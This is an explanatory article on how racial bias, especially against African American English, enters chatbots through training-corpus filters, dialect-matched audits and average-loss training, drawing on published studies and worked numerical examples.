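# The technical sources of racial bias in chatbots

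## How a chatbot is built and what counts as racial bias

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. Racial bias in a chatbot is a consistent difference in how it treats people of different races. It may give some groups less accurate answers, describe them more negatively, or judge them more harshly. Bias can enter at any stage, from the training text to the chatbot's reply.

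Most of the controlled evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many but not all Black Americans use. Researchers also call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). They usually compare it with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and that dominates edited text.

### One message, from corpus to reply

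A shopper viewing a jacket in the Amazon app might ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, "this here jacket machine washable?" or, in Standard American English, "is this jacket machine washable?" Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) put both versions to Rufus in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*.

Much of what determines the reply happened long before the shopper typed anything. The developer first gathered a pretraining corpus, the text from which the model learns to predict words. It then applied a corpus filter, a word list or classifier used to decide which documents to keep. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, filtered "for quality and safety" and drawn partly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. African American English (AAE) is scarce in such corpora.

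A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, either a whole word or part of one. The tokenizer splits the corpus into tokens during training, and later splits the shopper's question in the same way.

During pretraining, the model reads a sequence of tokens, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and then adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. To write a reply, it picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. A model trained this way can shift toward SAE even when the text it is continuing is AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives an example from a real tweet, "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of the six models in that study favored the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

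After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest public record of the later stages in *Olmo 3*, which released the data, code and intermediate versions of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, and then on long documents. Next, they finetuned the model on example answers, applied preference training and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for those that score well. Preference training pushes a model toward replies that people rated as better, often using a reward model that has learned to imitate those ratings.

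The last check is the safety filter, which blocks, softens or refuses content it classifies as harmful. It may be a separate classifier or behavior the model learned in training. Products also add their own parts. Rufus, for example, has a retrieval step that searches Amazon's catalog and customer reviews.

Rufus answered the SAE question correctly, giving the jacket's fabric and care instructions, but answered the AAE question with links to other jackets. Repeating a question consistently produced the same response, so the difference was not a one-time accident. One example proves little by itself, but Harvey and colleagues ran 720 prompts across six varieties of English and found that the minoritized dialects got lower-quality replies, and that typos widened the gap. Multi-VALUE, a program that applies linguists' rules to SAE sentences, produced the dialect versions. AAE speakers had checked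 the program's grammar in earlier work, but none of them wrote these questions.

An outsider cannot tell from the reply which stage failed. The model may have been trained on too few questions phrased this way, or the retrieval step may have treated "this here jacket" as a product search, and these problems need different fixes.

### The rules of African American English

People who know only SAE often mistake AAE for SAE with errors. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum shows in detail that AAE has its own rules and that a speaker can break them.

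The sentence "She be telling people she eight" shows two of them. The Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures (APiCS), an online reference work, records it in *Uses of the habitual marker*. In SAE, the sentence is "She is always telling people she is eight."

The "be" is the habitual "be", which marks something that happens repeatedly. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. APiCS's *Survey chapter* on AAE shows how exact the rule is. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical in AAE because it describes where churches generally put them. The same sentence about one particular pool is ungrammatical because a fixed pool can't be somewhere habitually.

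The second half, "she eight", has no "is". Linguists call this verb the copula, and AAE speakers may drop it only under certain conditions. According to Pullum, it must be in the present tense and unstressed, and it cannot be negated, have "I" as its subject, or be the habitual "be". So "Sue runnin" is fine for "Sue is running", but "I your puppet" is not AAE. Descriptions differ slightly on questions. Pullum says the copula stays when it opens a clause, as in "Is that you?", while APiCS records "He in your group?" as an ordinary question. The shopper's question about the jacket follows the APiCS pattern.

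Negative concord is the rule people most often mock as a "double negative". A negative verb requires negative words after it where SAE would have "any" or "ever": "I ain't never seen nothin' like it" is SAE "I haven't ever seen anything like it." Standard Italian works the same way. Non-Black speakers use it too; ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, from the University of Oregon's online resource on the variety, describes it as common to many vernacular dialects of American English.

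These rules matter for software because "correcting" a sentence can change its meaning. "Sue be singing" means that Sue sings habitually, so a system that changes it to "Sue is singing" turns it into a statement about what she is doing now.

AAE is also an imperfect stand-in for race. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* describes a continuum in which speakers use more or fewer of the features, and notes that some African Americans do not speak the variety while some other people do. The Black columnist William Raspberry, for example, did not know the dialect. In 1996 he published a mocking dialogue in the *Washington Post* in which a cab driver asks, "What you be talkin' 'bout, my man?" The driver means at this moment, so the habitual "be" is an error, and Pullum finds several more like it. Many speakers also switch toward SAE depending on whom they are with, sometimes from one sentence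 to the next.

A test with AAE text measures how a chatbot treats a way of writing. It does not directly measure how the chatbot treats Black users who write in SAE, and any harm it detects also affects users who are not Black but write with the same features. A gap between dialects may therefore differ in size from the gap between Black and white users.

### Three things called bias

The word "bias" has caused much confusion in this field. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that most did not seriously examine what bias is. About 16% gave only a vague reason for the work, or none. Different papers treated quite different findings as self-evident "racial bias". In some, a model associated the names of African Americans more closely with unpleasant words. In others, a toxicity detector scored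 tweets with features of African American English as more offensive. The first finding concerns associations with a group and the second concerns how a system treats what people write, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Racial bias has three distinct meanings here. The jacket question shows a *quality-of-service gap*, in which the system works less well for one group than for another. The shopper did not get an answer, though the reply insulted nobody. A *stereotype* appears in what the model says, as when it describes the writer of an AAE sentence as lazy. An *unequal decision* gives a person a different outcome, such as a lower place on a list of job applicants.

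Scholars classify these harms differently. Blodgett and colleagues use an older division between representational harm (portraying a group negatively or leaving it out) and allocational harm (distributing jobs or credit unfairly), and they count differences in performance as representational. Harvey and colleagues treat quality of service as a separate category because people come to a chatbot to get something done. Their scheme is more useful for chatbots because a wrong answer can do damage without any demeaning content.

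Researchers also tend to warn about one kind of bias and measure another. Of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 cited unfair allocation as a concern, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A more recent example is *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), which reports that models show more bias against AAE tweets when they compare them directly with SAE tweets, and warns that job candidates who write in AAE may get fewer interviews. This is plausible, but it needs separate evidence, because judging the author of a tweet is not the same as making a hiring decision.

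### Race cues and matched pairs

In a text-only conversation, race can influence a chatbot's reply only through the text. A *race cue* is anything in the text that signals race: a direct statement ("I'm a Black man"), a name that readers associate with one group, or a dialect. Bias is *overt* if it appears when the text names race, and *covert* if it appears when the text only implies race through a name or dialect.

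A chatbot can respond in opposite ways to a stated race and to dialect, so an audit that tests only one of them can miss bias. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the prompt named African Americans, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive. When the prompt gave only a sentence in African American English (AAE) and asked about its writer, they were all negative. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a split in refusals in two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Prompts that declared a Black user drew more refusals, while prompts phrased in AAE drew almost none.

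The standard tool for such work is the *matched pair*, two inputs that differ only in the race cue. It comes from the "matched guise" experiments of sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' traits. Hofmann and colleagues applied the idea to text by prompting a model to describe the writer of each version. One of their pairs begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in AAE and "I am so happy" in SAE.

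Let s(x) be the score of the model's output for input x, whether for accuracy, politeness or the prestige of the job it suggests. For n pairs of inputs, each with an AAE version aᵢ and an SAE version bᵢ, the measured effect of dialect is the average of s(aᵢ) − s(bᵢ). Both versions in a pair have the same topic and difficulty, so the effects of those cancel out. If the average differs from zero by more than chance allows, the difference is due to dialect.

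That last step depends on how well the texts are matched, and matching dialects is hard. Harvey and colleagues examined the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used, in which crowdworkers had translated AAE tweets into SAE. The instructions told the workers to fix punctuation, spell out acronyms and delete emoticons, which made the SAE versions more formal. The workers also removed swear words, against instructions. A search for common swear words found more in the AAE tweet than in its SAE translation in over 10% of pairs, so a model might well react to the swearing.

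Hofmann and colleagues had run checks that partly answer this objection. Negative associations appeared for each AAE feature they tested separately, including the habitual "be" and the dropped copula, and were stronger when the features were more frequent. Tests with Appalachian English and noisy text showed that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not fully explain the results. So formality and profanity probably do not create the effect, though they may have inflated it.

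Pairs written specifically for a test can also differ in more than dialect. In the experiment by Haq and Saldías, the AAE instruction opens with "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the SAE control only asks for a one-sentence response. The AAE version adds slang and a request for help along with the dialect, and the difference in the replies could come from any of them. Even perfectly matched pairs can miss some bias, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things, and a test that holds the topic fixed leaves out any bias related to topic. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also tested unmatched texts and got broadly consistent results.

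### Why nobody has to intend it

A matched-pair test compares outputs, so it needs no evidence about anyone's motives. Bias can enter at any stage from corpus to reply without a bad motive. For example, a developer cleans a corpus by removing text that a classifier marks as toxic, but Harvey and colleagues note that such filters disproportionately flag writing by and about minorities. Even if no code refers to race, the model then learns the patterns in the remaining text, including the link between a dialect and the contempt that some writers have shown for its speakers.

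The user doesn't have to do anything unusual either. The shopper with the jacket asked a plain question in a grammatical sentence and didn't mention race. She may never learn that the chatbot would have answered the same question in SAE, because each user sees only the reply to their own wording.

Bias that nobody intended can still result from people's choices. People pick the filter and write the instructions for the workers who label its training examples, and small decisions there can have large effects. Blodgett and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which workers marked tweets as offensive or not. Workers whom the researchers had first alerted to possible dialect differences were significantly less likely to mark tweets with AAE features as offensive. The other workers presumably meant no harm, but they judged the tweets by the norms they knew, and a classifier that learns from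 their labels will apply those norms to everyone.

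## Whose writing reaches the training corpus

Most of the text a language model learns from comes from the web, but most of the web never gets into a corpus. For example, Google trained its T5 model on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces how C4 was made from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The English pages in the snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens, and C4 held 156 billion, about 11%.

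Developers use rules and classifiers to choose training text because people can't read a billion pages. These filters favor punctuated prose that looks edited, so they can exclude African American English (AAE), since much of the AAE on the web is informal writing.

### One sentence on its way into a corpus

Take "She be telling people she eight" from the previous section, and suppose an aunt posts it as a comment on a family blog.

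A crawler has to find a page before its text can be considered for the training corpus. Common Crawl copies pages that anyone can open, so it doesn't collect what people say aloud or send in group chats.

C4's builders dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark such as a period, and every document with fewer than five sentences. People often leave the period off a comment, so the first rule can remove a comment whatever its grammar.

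Developers next use a language identification program to estimate the probability that a document is in English. The cutoff for keeping a document varies widely. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs from 0.5, which Meta used for its first LLaMA model, to 0.99, which C4 used with a different program. A page full of comments like the aunt's could pass one of these filters and fail the other.

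C4's builders deleted any page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words. A comment with none of these words was still removed if another commenter on the page used one.

Some developers also use a toxicity classifier, which may have learned from its human labelers to treat harmless AAE as offensive.

The last obstacle is a quality classifier, which learns to distinguish a few chosen sources from ordinary web pages. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI's chosen sources were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each document a score between 0 and 1:

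P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

Here x records which words and short word sequences the document contains, w holds a learned weight for each, and b is a constant. The weights are positive for sequences typical of the chosen sources and negative for those typical of other web pages. "She be" and "she eight" are rare in an encyclopedia, so they could well lower the score. OpenAI used the score to set the chance of keeping a document, so a low score made the aunt's page less likely to be kept but did not rule it out.

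Quality filters have changed since then. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes a newer method in which developers write a definition of good data and prompt an existing language model to rate documents against it. If the definition is educational value, a remark about a child's age will get a low rating in any dialect.

### The C4 word list

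Dodge and colleagues made the first large measurement of how these steps affect AAE by studying the C4 blocklist. The blocklist took its words from a list made to keep a search engine from suggesting them. It includes "sex", "porn" and a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The researchers rebuilt C4 without this one filter and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

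To find out whose English the blocklist removed, Dodge and colleagues used a dialect classifier that Su Lin Blodgett and two other researchers had published in 2016. The classifier, fitted to 60 million geolocated tweets using US census data on race, estimates the probability that a text is African American English (AAE), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or "other". Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to the most probable category. The blocklist had removed 42% of AAE documents and 32% of Hispanic-aligned documents, compared with 6.2% of White-aligned documents. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were White-aligned and 0.07% were AAE.

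Much of what the blocklist removed was harmless. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed documents into clusters by topic, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, law or politics. The researchers advised developers against using any blocklist to filter web text.

### Quality filters, class and topic

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 quality classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. School newspapers are useful here because census and school records provide detailed information about where each one comes from. In a regression on 968 schools, the classifier gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated places.

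Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial makeup of each school, the share of Black students had no significant effect. The study is therefore good evidence about class and place but provides little direct evidence about race. It also provides little evidence about AAE, since school newspapers are edited and teachers probably correct many dialect features before publication.

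The features that the classifier scored highly matter more for AAE. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. The "quality" score therefore mostly measured similarity to news and reference writing, so a personal story told to friends scores low whatever its dialect.

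Lucy and colleagues found the same dependence on topic across much more of the web. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, extracted what the owners wrote about their interests, jobs and locations, and applied ten filters to another page from each site. The quality classifiers behaved largely like topic filters. A classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and Reddit links kept many pages by news correspondents and game developers but removed many by home inspectors and real estate agents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters.

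Lucy and colleagues expected filters to keep more pages from organizations, which have paid editors, than from individuals, but nearly every filter removed organizations' pages more often. Informal personal writing is therefore not always at a disadvantage. The researchers left race out of the study because people seldom state it on such pages and guessing it would risk errors. They also started from pages that one language-identification program had already rated as probably English, so the study cannot show which pages that program removes.

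### How much AAE the open corpora contain

The most thorough study of AAE itself is the more recent *Data Caricatures*. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 publicly downloadable corpora, using samples of the largest, and counted the documents for which the 2016 dialect classifier rated AAE the most probable variety. The table gives their results for most of the corpora, along with a model trained on each where they name one.

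| Corpus | Model trained on it | Share of documents classed as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | none named | 0.18% (± 0.09) |
| Dolma | OLMo, first version | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | none | 0.11% |
| The Pile | GPT-J | 0.08% |
| C4 | T5 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | none named | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | OpenLLaMA | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | none named | 0.0009% |

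FineWeb-Edu is a baseline because it contains only the FineWeb documents that a classifier rated as educational. Its share of African American English (AAE) is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, which is the clearest sign in the table that filtering matters. By contrast, RedPajama-v2 had relatively little filtering.

These shares are tiny. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* puts the number of AAE speakers at over 30 million, roughly 9% of the US population. The corpus shares aren't directly comparable with that figure, because the corpora include English from around the world and many people who speak AAE at home write SAE in public. Even an unfiltered copy of the web would fall well short of 9%. The small share still affects accuracy, because training reduces the average error over the whole corpus, and AAE contributes little to that average.

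The counts are unreliable. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics check 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had flagged. The share in which they found AAE features ranged from 45%, where the classifier put the probability of AAE between 0.5 and 0.6, down to 23%, where it put the probability at 0.9 or higher. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or the names of rappers such as Lil Wayne. The classifier was fitted to tweets from the early 2010s and has evidently learned words that were popular with Black Twitter users, so it gives a high probability of AAE to pages full of those words.

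The true share of AAE in C4 may therefore be less than half the published one. It could also be higher, because the classifier may miss AAE that doesn't look like a tweet. The annotators checked only texts it had rated 0.5 or above, and about four-fifths of the C4 documents in the count were rated lower. AAE would still be scarce even if the published share were far too high or too low, but the exact percentages should be treated as only rough estimates. So should the removal rates that Dodge and colleagues reported, which depend on the same classifier.

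### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language identification, toxicity and quality. They took 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAE, and an equal number that it gave at least a 0.8 probability of being White-aligned. Because the filters use different scales, they converted each score x to z = (x − mean) / standard deviation, where a higher z means the document is more likely to be kept. Of the 16 filters, 13 gave the AAE documents lower scores on average than the White-aligned documents.

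This comparison of averages doesn't show how many documents each filter would remove, which depends on where a developer sets the cutoff. The sample is also a problem, because in C4 the annotators had confirmed AAE features in fewer than a third of the texts rated 0.8 or higher. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, much of the "AAE" sample was search-engine spam, which a good quality filter should reject. The AAE documents were also about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that most filters give shorter pages lower scores.

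Two of the three filters that did not score African American English (AAE) lower used Wikipedia as an example of good text. A filter that selects for encyclopedia-like writing therefore does not always penalize AAE.

A second experiment used sources more certain to contain AAE: transcribed interviews with Black speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews highest. This is mildly encouraging because interviews are the closest of the three to everyday speech, but such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues suggest that where developers get their text may affect AAE more than how they filter it. The experiment had no SAE interviews for comparison, and neither experiment used matched pairs, so some filters may penalize the topics and formats in which AAE appears online more than its grammar.

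The blocklist result is more reliable because it comes from comparing two versions of the same corpus. The counts by Deas and colleagues imply that the list removed about 37% of the documents classed as AAE, close to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues had found. The list also changed which AAE features remained. The dropped copula ("he running") was the most common AAE feature in these documents before the blocklist was applied, and it was much rarer afterward.

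*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters that developers had described. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made mentions of vulnerable groups scarcer in the data.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters, including the C4 word list and the toxicity classifier behind Dolma, on sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, but their sample deliberately overrepresented disagreements between automated systems. The audit covered gender and region but did not test dialect. One of its examples does involve race. Automated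 systems flagged a sentence about how the public received a Black woman singing about sex in the early 1970s, and the annotators would have kept it.

### Why more AAE text is not automatically better

Loosening the filters would let more AAE into the corpus, but much of the AAE on the web poorly reflects how people use it.

Some of the AAE in C4 comes from song lyrics. Of the C4 documents that the classifier labeled as AAE, 12% shared a run of at least eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics. Without the blocklist, the figure was nearly 15%. Deas and colleagues consider these figures minimums, because a changed spelling hides a match. However, eight tokens is only a short phrase, so a few of the matches may be coincidence. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people write to a chatbot in the style of a rap verse. Pretraining doesn't label texts as songs, so a model can't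 easily learn that lyrics are one genre among many.

Other texts seem to be imitations. The annotators judged 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. They thought 70% of those were not written by a person. The rest included posts from corporate social media accounts that used the dialect to sell things ("Ball out by clicking the link below") and forum posts that exaggerated it. The annotators had only the text to go on, and such judgments can be wrong. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators rated 21% of AAE texts by human authors as unnatural or probably not human. The 51% is well above that rate, but it is only an estimate of how many texts are imitations.

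Deas and colleagues also report that annotators found 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 stereotypical and 28.9% inappropriate for a model to produce. These two figures are much less reliable, because the annotators agreed about stereotypes no more often than expected by chance, and about appropriateness only slightly more often. Still, both rates were higher in the version of C4 without the blocklist. The list does remove some offensive material along with the other text it filters out, and a developer who simply dropped it would let that material back in.

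Everyday AAE is hard to collect in large quantities. The interviews in the second filter experiment come from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which linguists built from recorded conversations. One recent study used 272 of these interviews, totaling about 6.5 million characters, whereas C4 has 156 billion tokens. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting private conversations on a larger scale would raise problems of consent and privacy.

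The purpose of the extra text also matters, because a chatbot can understand AAE without writing it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sarah Finch and others that found African American users preferred chatbots that replied in SAE.

### The AAE that models write

If models learn AAE from a thin and distorted sample, the AAE they write might be distorted too. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, tested this with three models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B. They had each model write 1,000 interviews in the role of an African American man or woman from a particular city, and many thousands of tweets in AAE. They counted grammatical features in the output and compared the counts with those from the CORAAL interviews and real tweets. The table shows the frequency of three of the seven features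 per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | Speakers | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be", interviews | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Negative concord, interviews | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| "Ain't", interviews | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44.1 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 87.9 |
| Negative concord, tweets | 249.8 | 71.7 | 267.3 | 205.0 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242.3 | 201.8 | 880.5 | 116.3 |

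In the interviews, all three models used habitual "be" less than half as often as speakers did, and used much less negative concord. But some of the models overused other features. Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as speakers did, while GPT-4o-mini almost never used it but dropped the copula nearly twice as often as speakers did. In the tweets, Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did. A speaker would probably notice that something was off, even when each sentence followed the dialect's rules.

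The models also used the features with different grammatical subjects than speakers did. For each of four features, Dunlap and McCoy identified the ten subjects that speakers used with it most often, such as "they" or "everybody" with habitual "be". The models never used the feature with many of these subjects.

The content was also distorted. Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews from each model and repeatedly found absent fathers, gangs and poverty, with basketball or the army as the way out. The tone was often upbeat, and GPT-4o-mini's interviews were clearly more positive than the real ones, so a simple check for negative language would not have caught the stereotypes.

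The interview prompt gave the speaker's race and asked for natural speech, but it did not ask for AAE. Part of the gap in the interviews may therefore come from models producing SAE for Black characters, which many real speakers would also use in an interview. The tweet prompt did ask for AAE, and the pattern in the tweets is much more mixed.

Dunlap and McCoy report that the programs that counted the features were at least 96% accurate on a small hand-checked sample. This is less reassuring for a feature as rare as habitual "be", because a program that never detected it would still be about 99.7% accurate on the interviews. The same programs counted features in both the human and the model text, so the comparisons are more reliable than the individual figures.

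None of this proves that the pretraining corpus is the cause. Dunlap and McCoy point out that later training, which discourages language that raters find improper, could also suppress these features. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models and found that, of the AAE features it examined, negative concord and other grammatical features did the most to push the models toward SAE. All six had also undergone later training, so that study can't separate the two possible causes either.

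### Corpora that outsiders cannot inspect

To separate them, researchers would need to know what text the models were trained on, and for the most widely used chatbots they don't. Deas and colleagues could not examine the corpora behind GPT-4o or Llama 3 because the companies have not released them. The phrase "for quality and safety" in OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't identify a word list, a classifier or a cutoff. Lucy and colleagues tried to rebuild filters from published descriptions, but some of the descriptions were too vague to follow.

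Open corpora are a reasonable guide to closed commercial ones, since some were built to imitate them and nearly all draw on Common Crawl. But the share of African American English (AAE) differs by a factor of about 25 even between RedPajama and RedPajama-v2. A closed corpus could fall anywhere in that range or outside it, particularly if the company has licensed private text or added text written by other models. Studies like these also test one filter at a time, while developers apply several in a row, and the combined effect on AAE could be larger than any single filter's.

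A company could answer part of the question without releasing its corpus. Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers publish each word list along with how often it flags text about different groups. Developers could do the same for dialects if someone first builds a better way to recognize AAE than a classifier fitted to old tweets.

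## Why training on average error leaves small groups with more errors

African American English (AAE) makes up only about a thousandth of a typical corpus, so a model can finish pretraining with a very low average error and still predict AAE much worse than Standard American English (SAE).

### How the errors add up

A model's loss at each position in a text depends on the probability P that it gave to the next token:

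loss = −ln P(the token that actually came next)

If the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gives 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the model to lower the mean loss over the corpus.

Sorting the documents by dialect splits this mean into parts:

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …

L₁ is the *group error* for the first group, the model's average loss on that group's text, and α₁ is the group's share of the tokens. Suppose AAE makes up 0.1% of the tokens. Halving the loss on AAE from 4 to 2 would lower L by 0.002, about as much as cutting the loss on everything else from 3 to 2.998.

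The weights in this sum are shares of the corpus, not of the chatbot's users. If 9% of the questions users asked a chatbot were in AAE, matching AAE speakers' share of the US population, AAE would have 90 times as much weight in the average error users experienced as it had in pretraining.

Error rates do differ between groups in practice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measured perplexity, which is e raised to the mean loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Llama-3.1-70B had a perplexity of 67.7 on AAE tweets and 15.5 on SAE versions of them. Across the six open models in the study, perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high on the AAE tweets as on the SAE versions. Part of that difference is probably because another language model wrote the SAE versions, and language models tend to predict such text more easily.

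### When one prediction has to serve both groups

A small group's low weight in the average does little harm if training can lower both groups' errors at once, but it does more when lowering one group's error raises the other's. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which a model has to output a single number for everyone. In this example, 90% of people need the number −1, the other 10% need 1, and each person's error is the distance from the number they need. If the model outputs 0, everyone has an error of 1. If it outputs −1, the majority has no error, the minority has an error of 2, and the average falls to 0.2. Each step toward the minority's number raises the majority's total error by nine times as much as it lowers the minority's, so the average is lowest at exactly the majority's number.

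A language model can predict African American English (AAE) after AAE and Standard American English (SAE) after SAE, but it has to make one prediction for both when the text so far doesn't show the dialect. Suppose that after the opening word "She", 999 documents in 1,000 continue with "is" and one continues with the habitual "be" of AAE. The model minimizes its average loss by giving "be" a probability of 0.001, which makes the loss 6.9 on the AAE document and almost zero on the others. Splitting the probability evenly between the two words would cut the loss on the AAE document to 0.69, but it would raise the average from 0.008 to 0.69.

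A good model should adjust its predictions once AAE features appear in the text. The six open models adjusted too little. Even after an AAE opening, all of them had lower perplexity on the SAE continuation than on the AAE one, so ambiguous openings can't be the whole explanation.

Another conflict arises because a model can store only so much information. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare training to packing a knapsack, in which space goes to whatever lowers the total loss most. They trained small models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts in the biographies when they made up 30% of the text or less, but about 80% when they made up 40%. Below the threshold, longer training didn't help. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost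 nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

The threshold falls as models grow. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, the measured trend implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They also saw a sudden jump for a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to memorized facts. But the grammar of a dialect takes up much less of a model's capacity than hundreds of thousands of biographies, so in today's large models, limited capacity is probably a bigger problem for rare facts than for AAE grammar.

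### How a group's error depends on its data

The weighted sum shows why training neglects a small group, but it doesn't show how large the group's error will be. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling model for that:

error of group g ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from everyone. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and σ, τ and δ can differ between groups.

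- **σ² n_g^(−p)** is error that only the group's own data can reduce. For AAE, this would include the habitual "be", which SAE text cannot teach. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) fits this reading. Models generally found missing phrases harder to predict in AAE than in matching mainstream text, and the gap was largest for verb phrases, where the two grammars differ a great deal.
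- **τ² n^(−q)** is error that anyone's data can reduce. AAE and SAE share most of their vocabulary, so SAE text also teaches a model much of what it needs for AAE.
- **δ** is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, for instance because the labels are wrong or the outcome is unpredictable.

The exponents p and q set how quickly the benefit of more data diminishes. With p = 0.25, halving the group-specific part takes 16 times as much data from the group.

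Rolf and colleagues use a linear regression to show how this form can arise. Two groups have the same slopes but different baselines. Everyone's examples help to estimate the slopes, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its baseline, which adds an error proportional to 1/n_g for that group. They assume the scaling model holds only above some minimum number of examples per group, so it doesn't cover the range in which the models of Gu and colleagues learned nothing.

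### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not fitted to any chatbot. A corpus has a billion documents with a minority share of 0.1%, and σ² = τ² = 2, p = q = 0.25 and δ = 0.05 for both groups. The minority has a million documents, so its error is 6.32% + 1.12% + 5% = 12.45%. The majority's error is 1.12% + 1.12% + 5% = 7.25%. Both totals were calculated before rounding the terms.

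| Corpus | Minority error | Majority error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion documents, 0.1% minority | 12.45% | 7.25% | 5.20 |
| 10 billion documents, 0.1% minority | 9.19% | 6.27% | 2.92 |
| 1 billion documents, 1% minority | 9.68% | 7.25% | 2.43 |

Adding nine billion documents of the same mix, which makes the dataset ten times larger, narrows the error gap between the groups from 5.2 points to 2.9. Replacing nine million majority documents with minority ones instead narrows it slightly more and raises the majority's error by only about 0.003 points.

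Neither change reduces a gap in δ. If δ were 0.07 for the minority and 0.05 for the majority, two percentage points of the gap would remain however large the corpus became. This could happen if the people who label the data regularly misread AAE, since more labels from them would contain the same errors.

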